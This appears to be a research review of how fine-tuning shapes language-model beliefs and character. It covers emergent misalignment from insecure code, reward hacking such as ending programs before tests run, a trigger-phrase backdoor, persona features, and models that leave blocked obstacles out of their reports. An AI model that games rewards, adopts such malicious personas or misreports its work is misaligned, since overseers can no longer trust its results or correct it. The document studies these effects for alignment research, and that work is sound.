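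Plausibility still mattered when a user pushed back twice, and the model abandoned egregious claims more readily than most others. It also held weakly to claims about events after its training data ended, though these were the easiest to implant with documents. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model had no earlier knowledge of these events and so attributed the claims to the prompt. A model can therefore fail to treat a claim as something it already knew, even when the claim contradicts nothing it knows.

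The researchers looked for internal signs of doubt by translating the activations of middle layers into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often when the tag contained a false claim. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false claims as for true ones. This check is useful because the model's answers alone could have hidden disbelief. A later stage of training had rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag.

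### Slow learning and spillover

Work on ordinary facts had already suggested that fine-tuning is a poor way to add knowledge. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that models were slow to learn examples with unfamiliar facts, and that as they eventually learned them, they became more likely to invent answers about things they had known before. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning may be more useful for getting a model to apply existing knowledge than for giving it more.

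*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a similar pattern for facts about individual people. Fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged its knowledge of the people it had learned about in pretraining, well before it had learned the new ones. Mixing in some of the old facts helped only partly. So when a model needs many examples to learn something unlikely, the extra training can also damage other things the model has learned.

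Training a model on a surprising fact can also lead it to use that fact in unrelated contexts. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), a model trained to say that mammals appeared 79 million years ago then used 79 for how fast mammals run, how far they travel and their DNA content. Training on mundane or randomly jumbled facts had much less of this effect. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model trained on a text about the colour vermilion began to give vermilion as the colour of skin, polluted water and sand. The less probable the key word was before training, the more the model tended to use it in unrelated contexts afterwards.

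The gradient account gives a plausible reason. Suppose the odds against a word are a million to one, training raises it to even odds in one sentence, and half of the change in its logit carries over to other questions about colour. The word's odds in those questions rise a thousandfold. If the word had started at nine to one against, the same carry-over would only triple them. Jumbled facts fit this arithmetic only if less of the change carries over, perhaps because a scrambled sentence has little in common with a sensible question.

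Spillover complicates the idea of reach, because training can have wide effects without producing a deeper belief, as when a model describes sand as vermilion. The equivalent for a trait might be a model that is trained to admit when it is guessing and then starts to say "I'm guessing" about its own name.

### When a new belief has to replace an old association

Jose and Stastny (2026) connect these experiments to dispositions in *Shallow Beliefs* by asking whether an implanted belief changes what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating, for instance by ending a program before any test can run. Learning to cheat can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In their experiments, a system prompt that called cheating acceptable during training prevented this wider misbehavior.

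They tried to get the same protection by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking when asked about it directly, in related tasks and in debates. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. After learning to cheat, models that had seen the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the protective prompt.

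The same method worked when it didn't have to replace an existing association. After training on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, models that learned to reward hack also adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents adds a new association more predictably than it overrides an existing one.

That resembles the contrast between recent news and the law of gravity, but the comparison is less clean. The documents in favour of reward hacking also taught the model about the cheats and raised its misalignment on one test before any reinforcement learning. They may have strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct just by discussing the two together. Still, the model passed behavioural tests much like those of Slocum and colleagues and then learned the wrong lesson from later training, so passing those tests doesn't guarantee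 that a belief will guide what a model learns next.

### Characters with an unlikely mix of traits

A persona whose traits rarely occur together is the closest equivalent of an implausible fact. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked models to write as people with two stated attributes, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Models were on average 9.7% less steerable towards incongruous personas like this one than towards personas whose opinions matched their group. The gap was largest for political personas, where it appeared in every model. For race and gender, it affected GPT-3.5-Turbo less.

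The prompt stated both attributes, so the model didn't have to guess either. Liu, Diab and Fried suggest that models overgeneralise from the description of the group. On the character account, the model associates the word "liberal" with a cluster of other opinions, and one explicit instruction doesn't always outweigh them. Safety training probably doesn't penalise portraying a liberal who wants a bigger navy, so this result is better evidence for the effect of a low prior than most work on role-play.

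The evidence from models playing villains is more ambiguous. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading chat models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and a scene. A judge model then deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character.

| Type of character | Share of the source data | Average score |
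|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models playing villains badly, and the scores give them some support. The sharpest drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, and accounts for 0.43 of the total 0.59 points, although egoists are slightly more common in this data than paragons. If rarity were the cause, the sharpest drop should come between egoists and villains, who are about ten times rarer than egoists. The models lost the most points for failing to portray traits such as deceit and manipulation, which developers train against.

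The models also tended to replace subtle malice with open aggression. General suppression of bad behaviour wouldn't explain this, since developers train against aggression too. Scheming may be harder to write than open aggression, or honesty training may affect lies more than threats. The shares in the table also come from fictional scenes, which may differ from the models' pretraining data.

The same issue arises when a model plays a weak student, a role with no moral content. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) considers models playing pupils who do badly at mathematics, so that real pupils could learn by correcting their mistakes. It notes that research on personas has mostly looked at competent characters, which matches what developers usually train models to be. Pretraining text presumably contains plenty of wrong homework, so if a chat model can't make a believable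 mistake in fractions, the cause is more likely to be training for correct answers than a low prior on such mistakes.

To separate the two causes, researchers could give the same scenes to a base model and to the chat model made from it, then compare the probabilities each assigns to a line that fits the character and one that doesn't. If the base model favoured a manipulative uncle's lie over a frank confession by 20 to 1, but the chat model favoured the confession, the character would have had a high prior and post-training would be responsible for the difficulty. If both models turned the liberal who wants a bigger navy into a pacifist, the difficulty would come from pretraining. Yi and colleagues tested only chat models, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the problem existed before post-training.

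## Why a narrow lesson can change the whole character

Training on 40,000 documents gave Llama 3.3 70B only a shallow belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law. In emergent misalignment, much less training on one subject changes how a model behaves on many others. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming.

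The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers in 20% of samples for eight questions they had selected, and in 6% for 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In this kind of test, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

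Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. According to the character account, this is because a helpful programmer is as likely as a malicious one to write insecure code for a lecturer who asks for an example, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

Many other kinds of data have the same effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning can also cause this. OpenAI rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers or vulnerable code, and the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The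 effect was stronger in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

Training on harmless data can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became broadly misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives ill intent even in this harmless data, though that explanation is less plausible for unpopular tastes than for insecure code.

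### Inoculation prompting

If presenting bad code as teaching material prevents the wider damage, a developer could add a similar explanation to any dataset with an unwanted trait. In inoculation prompting, the developer does this by using a system prompt to request the unwanted trait during training. The developer then removes the prompt before using the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on mathematics problems whose answers were written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

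In experiments on emergent misalignment, adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by datasets of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset and showed it without the prompt. A more specific prompt, about code with subtle errors, also worked for the insecure code. A nearly identical prompt describing an ordinary coding assistant didn't, so not just any system prompt will work.

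The prompt also has to describe the right pattern. In one test, half of 12,000 coding examples contained a trigger phrase and insecure code, and the rest contained neither. The trained model misbehaved when the trigger appeared. A prompt that described the assistant as evil was much less effective than one that described it as evil only in the presence of an unusual token, even though the second prompt didn't identify the token.

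Both accounts of the prior can explain these results. On the character account, an assistant that speaks Spanish when told to gives no evidence that it prefers Spanish. On the gradient account, the prompt makes the training replies more likely, which leaves less to learn. If the prompt raises the probability of a Spanish reply from 0.001 to 0.9, the push from each demonstration falls from 0.999 to 0.1. Tan and colleagues favour a version of the gradient account, in which less surprising data puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour across all contexts.

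Researchers tested whether the prompt could rely on an association the model had only just learned. They trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then worked about as well as explicitly mentioning Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than explicitly mentioning capitals.

An experiment could separate the accounts by making the bad reply likely without excusing it. For example, the prompt could include the insecure code, described as copied from a forum, and ask for safe code. The model might well repeat code it had just seen, so the gradient account predicts little broad misalignment. But a helpful programmer would not answer a request for safe code with that code, so on the character account the reply should still count as evidence of malice or incompetence.

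Before training, a developer needs to check that the prompt brings out the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that several prompts often failed to produce bad advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the model refused. "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. The paper cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts eliciting a trait more strongly tend to inoculate against it better. The trait can still return in an inoculated model. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought it back more often if they put the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training.

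### Two explanations for the spread

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why the narrow lesson spreads. On the inference account, which is the character account applied to bad data, it spreads because the model uses the same estimate of the author on every subject. On the accumulation account, it spreads because training changes the internal directions that help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect unrelated behaviour too.

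| Test | If the data is evidence about an author | If breadth is a by-product of training |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the effect of the very first update | It already favours broad misalignment, more so when the data implies bad intent | The link to broad misalignment builds up during training |
| Remove the model's representation of a reckless author during training | Broad misalignment doesn't form | Training spreads the lesson by other routes |
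| Spread the same amount of bad data over more subjects | Broad misalignment increases | Broad misalignment is diluted |

The last prediction follows because bad advice in several fields makes narrower explanations less likely. Someone who gives bad medical advice may just be ignorant of medicine, but if they also give bad advice on investments, climbing and code, they are more likely to be reckless in general.

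The first test separates the accounts less well than the table suggests. In Ren and Sutherland's analysis, the factor K, which governs how much an update on one prompt affects another, also depends on the model's state before the update. A gradient account can therefore predict a link from the first step without any inference about authors. It less readily predicts that identical pieces of code would have different effects when their stated purposes differ.

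### A persona feature in GPT-4o

OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler features, to look for a representation of a bad character. The researchers trained it on the base model underlying GPT-4o because they assumed the important features had formed during pretraining. They then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on incorrect answers.

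One feature grew notably more active after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. In pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, though some were incoherent or ended abruptly. Subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The misalignment almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code but fell less in one trained on bad legal information.

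Good behaviour was also easy to restore. When OpenAI trained the insecure-code model on secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0% after 30 steps, or 120 examples, a fiftieth of the number Betley and colleagues had used to cause the problem. On the character account, the ordinary Assistant may still have been fairly probable after the bad training, so a little evidence was enough to bring it back.

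### Removing and adding a persona subspace

The OpenAI researchers found their feature by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead extracted a candidate feature from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model first wrote a reply under a neutral system prompt. It then processed that reply twice, once after a prompt that called the speaker dangerously reckless and once after one that called the speaker carefully cautious. Because the reply was identical both times, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

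Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code. For each subject, the main directions of difference formed a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. These four persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. Overlap well above random is expected, because the same contrast between speakers should have something in common across subjects. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. But the part the persona subspaces shared lay mostly outside the part the style subspaces shared, so tone alone doesn't explain the persona overlap.

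Nadaf first measured how the initial update would change the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, on questions unrelated to the training data. In 69% of the 75 groups of questions, an update on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than an update on the same code framed as educational. The difference was only about 7% of the effect the two updates shared, and an update on ordinary chat data pushed further towards misaligned answers than insecure code did. Intent therefore had a detectable effect in this test, but something else caused most of the shift.

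Nadaf next removed the persona subspace from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tune. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% across 83 questions and three training runs. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. This shows that the choice of directions mattered, although a random subspace normally carries much less of a model's activity than a meaningful one, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for activity.

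The reverse experiment added the subspace to the original model at increasing strengths, without fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment at any strength.

Removing the subspace only after the harmful training had much less effect, eliminating 36% of the misalignment. When Nadaf instead blocked weight updates along the same directions and left the activations alone, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. So the model seems to need these directions active to learn the disposition, but can store what it learns in other parts of its weights.

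In the last test, Nadaf kept the amount of bad data fixed and drew it from either one subject or four. Training on four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more than adding together four separately trained adapters did. But when the measure also included the probability of aligned answers, the difference changed sign. In sampled answers, the four-subject model was misaligned 26.9% of the time and the single-subject models 15.4% on average, a difference that chance could explain. A model trained on just code and finance was misaligned 41.0% of the time. Nadaf counts this test in favour of the inference account, but it is the weakest evidence of the three tests.

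### What the subspace experiments leave open

The removal experiment also erased the narrow lesson, with the score for how well the model had learned it falling from 0.902 to 0.000. Part of that drop comes from how the score is defined, because it counts badly aligned answers on the training subject as success and the intervention made all the answers aligned. Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent a bad character at all. A model that can't represent a reckless adviser might be safe in this test but poor at writing novels or spotting fraud.

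A more serious problem is that the original framing control didn't work on this model. After full training, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and the supposedly harmless educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. The inference account is appealing largely because of the finding that a stated purpose blocks the effect. In Nadaf's experiments, the only remaining support for that finding is a small difference in the first update.

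These results come from one 14-billion-parameter model and one method of fine-tuning. The removal and injection results are good evidence that a representation of a reckless speaker, already present before harmful fine-tuning, helps cause broad misalignment in that model. They don't show that the model infers an author from the data, because gradient updates could strengthen the same representation without any such inference. The representation may also have come from post-training rather than pretraining, since the model had already been through both.

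### Looking for personas in base models

Evidence on that last question comes from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. Researchers make each vector by contrasting replies that show the trait with replies that show its opposite. Both this method and the way they use the vectors are much like those of Bigelow and colleagues for steering vectors.

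In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, the model whose demonstrations Rosser and Lee filtered. They looked for vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex who meant to cause harm, and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

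Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector was still weak when pretraining ended. Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, but those of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell only after preference training.

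This makes it more plausible that Nadaf's subspace originates in pretraining. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied a different model and contrasted evil with harmlessness, not recklessness with caution. Extracting Nadaf's subspace from the base version of Qwen2.5-14B would be a direct test, and Nadaf calls it the most valuable measurement still to make.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they steered an aligned model with a single feature, as many as 62% of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a public pretraining collection for text associated with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This shows what kind of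 text the features respond to, but only retraining without that text could show that the features depend on it.

The helpful Assistant also seems to derive from characters learned in pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each. The roles differed most along a direction with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and consultants, analysts and reviewers at the other. The models' default Assistant lay close to the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant.

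They added this direction to two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". With the direction added, the speakers in the completions were more often therapists or consultants and less often described a religious or spiritual purpose. In Gemma, the main differences between roles were also nearly identical before and after post-training. But in that comparison the base model only processed answers that the chat model had written, so the result shows that the base model can distinguish the roles, but not that it would play them the same way.

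A model can move away from the Assistant without becoming malicious. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B was more likely to answer harmful questions when it was far from the Assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Yet "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Nadaf's subspace partly overlaps the corresponding direction in the model Nadaf studied. When Nadaf removed only the part that didn't overlap, misalignment still fell to 0.0%, so the intervention wasn't working just by changing how strongly the model played the Assistant.

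### Whether training could have found a narrower solution

A model that gives bad financial advice and is otherwise normal would fit the training data as well as one that is generally malicious. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the narrower kind of model by varying the learning rate. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to move the model away from its current solution. They looked for a run with a training loss at least as low as another's and clearly better behaviour elsewhere.

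Zhang and colleagues found none, and the largest advantage of this kind shrank as they sampled more answers, as it would if it were mostly noise. In most cases, the better a model fitted the bad data, the more broadly misaligned it became. They also cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

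Narrow solutions do exist, however. Tan and colleagues' models, trained with an inoculation prompt, kept writing insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. Changing the learning rate affects the path training takes through possible solutions but doesn't favor a narrow one, whereas the inoculation prompt changes what training rewards.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each misaligned model with the pretrained model, question by question. If harmful fine-tuning only undid post-training, questions that drew harmful answers from the pretrained model should also draw them from the misaligned model. The average correlation was 0.30 on both 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harmful subjects. That accounts for about 9% of the variation, so the pretrained model's answers are a poor predictor of where misalignment will appear. The models' activations on a question before fine-tuning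 were better predictors, accounting for 20 to 50%.

They also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. Good chemistry answers are poor evidence of malice, so some of the misalignment probably comes from the models forgetting earlier safety training rather than from bad content in the answers.

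In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict which questions would draw harmful answers afterwards. They measured the distance between the model's activations on each of 822 test prompts and its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. There was almost no sign of this pattern before the harmful training. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which usually makes a correlation stronger than for single prompts.

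The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, with a function that returned the advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Putting the same content into code instead of conversation cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. Conversational data probably has more effect because the test questions also ask for advice or opinions.

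They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different models. The directions from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but the medical-advice direction had almost nothing in common with the one from a model trained on insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the model's own direction reduced it to 1.3%. Earlier reports of a single shared direction were based mostly on models trained on advice, which may be why the directions looked so similar.

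Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. As further evidence, they told unmodified models to be evil and found no consistent link between harmful answers and distance from the training data. The average correlation across four models was −0.08, but individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so some had strong correlations. The results are evidence against the idea that a single villain replaces the Assistant in every conversation. They are still compatible with a bad character that becomes more likely in situations resembling the training data. The gradient account would predict the same pattern if K is larger for similar prompts.

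### How robust the effect is

Some researchers doubt that the effect is as strong or uniform as early reports suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, misalignment seemed to disappear within 40 safe examples and not return during the second round of risky training, as if the model had become immune.

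The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that the adapter's weights abruptly change direction when misalignment begins. They did produce misalignment themselves, but they argue that published demonstrations may overstate how robust the effect is.

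Nadaf replies that the difference in length was in safe answers Rao and colleagues generated for their own experiment, not in the datasets of the studies they criticise. This fairly limits the criticism. OpenAI used 120 examples of secure code to restore GPT-4o, so answer length need not explain that recovery too. But the case shows that a superficial difference between good and bad data can easily look like a change of character, so any claim about how few examples restore good behaviour needs a check for such differences.

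*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, and perhaps also makes it favour darker ones. Costa and Vicente had models from four families answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people, such as a senior tour guide in the Himalayas, and asked each question ten times.

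After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale 19% of the time before training and 73% afterwards. The models also became less consistent when answering the same question in the same role, with a measure of this consistency falling by 75% on average. Their general knowledge showed no clear decline, and GPT-4o could still follow the answer format perfectly in a neutral task.

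Much of this also happened after training on secure code, though. GPT-4o's share of extreme answers rose to 48%, and consistency across the four families fell by 60%. So fine-tuning on code seems to blur characters in general, and insecure code blurs them more. A more telling comparison is with the original models playing deliberately toxic characters. They gave low ratings to care and fairness, but most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. If those models had become one of the toxic characters, their answers should have looked more like the answers those characters gave. Costa and Vicente accept that a shift to a darker Assistant could occur alongside the damage.

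The usual test of eight questions may also miss a good deal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and abuse. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data and, for 12 of the datasets, trained a control model on good answers to the same prompts. If r₀ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r₁ the rate after it, their score is

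(r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀),

the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% scores 0.2.

The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The control models scored near zero, which is good evidence that bad content matters and that the test questions alone didn't produce the effect. However, Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests and gave many more incoherent answers, so part of its high score may reflect lost ability.

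Scores on the eight-question test correlated strongly with the overall amount of misalignment (0.84) but were a poor guide to its type. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on that test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Insecure code, the dataset that began this line of research, produced an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions across the models, yet raised discrimination by 0.18. A single "evil" character would not easily explain such varied results. Proponents of the character account could appeal to several characters, such as a bigot, a flatterer and a con man, but they would then need to predict which character each dataset should favour.

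Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and relied on judge models whose scores a single person checked. They also caution against taking the result for Qwen3.8-27B as proof of resistance. Its rate of bad behaviour barely changed, from 13.5% to 13.7%, perhaps because the model was hard to corrupt or because the training changed too little of it. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, which lets a model relate each token to all the earlier ones, and the adapters didn't change the mechanism used in the other 48.

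## Habits that developers have tried and failed to remove

Fine-tuning that changes too little of the network may leave a model's behaviour as it was, whether the training was harmful or meant to correct an unwanted habit. Here, a habit is called stubborn if it persists after an attempt to remove that habit in particular. A verbal tic that nobody has tried to train out may be very common without being stubborn.

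A habit can persist for at least three reasons. It may be part of how the base model represents an assistant, so almost any assistant training brings it back. Later training stages may keep rewarding the habit and restore it after an earlier stage removed it. Or the corrective training may not cover the situations where the habit appears, as when a developer trains a model to be brief in short chats but it rambles at the end of long coding sessions. Measuring the habit in the base model, after each training stage, and on prompts unlike those used in training helps distinguish these causes.

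### Goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, mainly among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT's replies.

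OpenAI traced this to reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same problem. The reward may have favoured the words themselves or a playful style that came with them, as in trait hitchhiking. The audit doesn't show which, but training would make the words more common in either case.

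OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The gradient account can explain this if training raised the words' log-odds about equally in both settings. The habit could also spread because developers often reuse a model's outputs as demonstrations. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

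OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added a written instruction to Codex, its coding agent, not to talk about these and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

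This habit lasted through several releases and grew because of post-training, so a habit's persistence doesn't prove that it came from pretraining. Base models may well associate playful, nerdy characters with goblins, which would have made the words easier to reward. But judging by OpenAI's figures, the words multiplied because of the reward and the reused data.

It is also unclear whether the goblin habit resisted training, since the attempt to train it away came too late for GPT-5.5. A fair test would need a model trained entirely after the clean-up, and there seems to be no public count of goblin mentions for the GPT-6 models. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of testing on earlier GPT models, with and without the Codex instruction, in which basic one-turn chats produced no goblins. A test like that could easily miss a habit that shows up mostly in long coding sessions.

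OpenAI has since used written instructions against a more serious habit. In November 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two of OpenAI's tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. Such instructions help only in products that include them, and the tendency presumably remains when developers use the model without them.

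### Why short answers are hard to get

Instructions are less effective against answers that go on too long. In *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, Han (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same 240 user requests but with different target replies. The baseline copy learned to answer in proportion to the question, the expansive copy learned to add context and extra help to avoid saying too little, and the minimal copy learned to give only what was needed. Han tested all three on 50 new requests in Chinese, with instructions to keep the answer within bounds.

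| Instruction | Baseline (characters) | Expansive (characters) | Minimal (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give enough information without rambling | 23 | 34 | 29 |
| Cover only the request | 22 | 40 | 27 |
| Add no help that the user didn't ask for | 24 | 29 | 27 |

The expansive model's excess over the baseline could be due to chance in the bottom row, but not in the other two. Among 24 of the expansive model's answers, those written under an instruction to be minimal averaged 75 characters, and the rest averaged 56. In a 7-billion-parameter version in which all three copies shared one system prompt, the expansive model again wrote longer answers than the baseline, averaging 82 characters to the baseline's 33.

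Some of the excess came from failing to stop. When Han supplied the start of an answer that was already sufficient, the larger expansive model stopped there in 3 of 100 cases and the baseline in 49. The rest came from planning to include too much. In a replication with another small model, SmolLM2, Han asked for the same information in fewer words, and the expansive model shortened its answers by 25% and the baseline by 38%. When Han asked them to cut content instead, both shortened their answers by about 65%. Specifying what to drop may therefore work when "be concise" does not.

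Emoji are easy to recognise, so a model can leave them out without judging anything else about the reply. To be brief, it has to judge how much is enough, leave out the rest and stop, when it could continue after any sentence. Han suggests that completeness, caution and helpfulness are linked, so a request for less works against all three. In tests of six released models, caveats, suggested next steps and moralising sometimes remained after instructions to leave them out. Han also thinks the habit of writing long replies may be close to the base model's tendency to keep writing, in which case post-training would only strengthen that tendency.

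But further training reduced the habit that had persisted despite instructions. Preference training towards minimal replies cut the expansive Qwen model's answers from 40 characters to 13 when it was told to cover only the request, though the test had just 12 items. The same training worked less well on SmolLM2, whose average fell from 226 characters to 165, still above the baseline's 138. Han's target replies also differed in length, so the expansive model may partly have learned to write more regardless of what it was helping with. The study is therefore good evidence that a trained habit can be hard for a user to switch off, but weaker evidence that it is hard for a developer to remove.

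### Habits tied to the wording of a prompt

Developers may also be wrong about what triggers a habit. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, point out that developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model can learn to link that behaviour to an accidental feature of the chunk's prompts. In the data for Tülu 3, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The model sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code.

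Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of rejecting correct sums, which Marks and colleagues explained as a character written badly, also depends on how the question is worded. Murray and colleagues tried dozens of phrasings 20 times each. Haiku answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" every time, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is two+five=seven?", so a developer who tested only the last two would miss the habit. A contrary character, or one unsure of its arithmetic, should have trouble with all three. This favours an explanation based on surface features, though the researchers found no clear rule for which phrasings trigger the habit.

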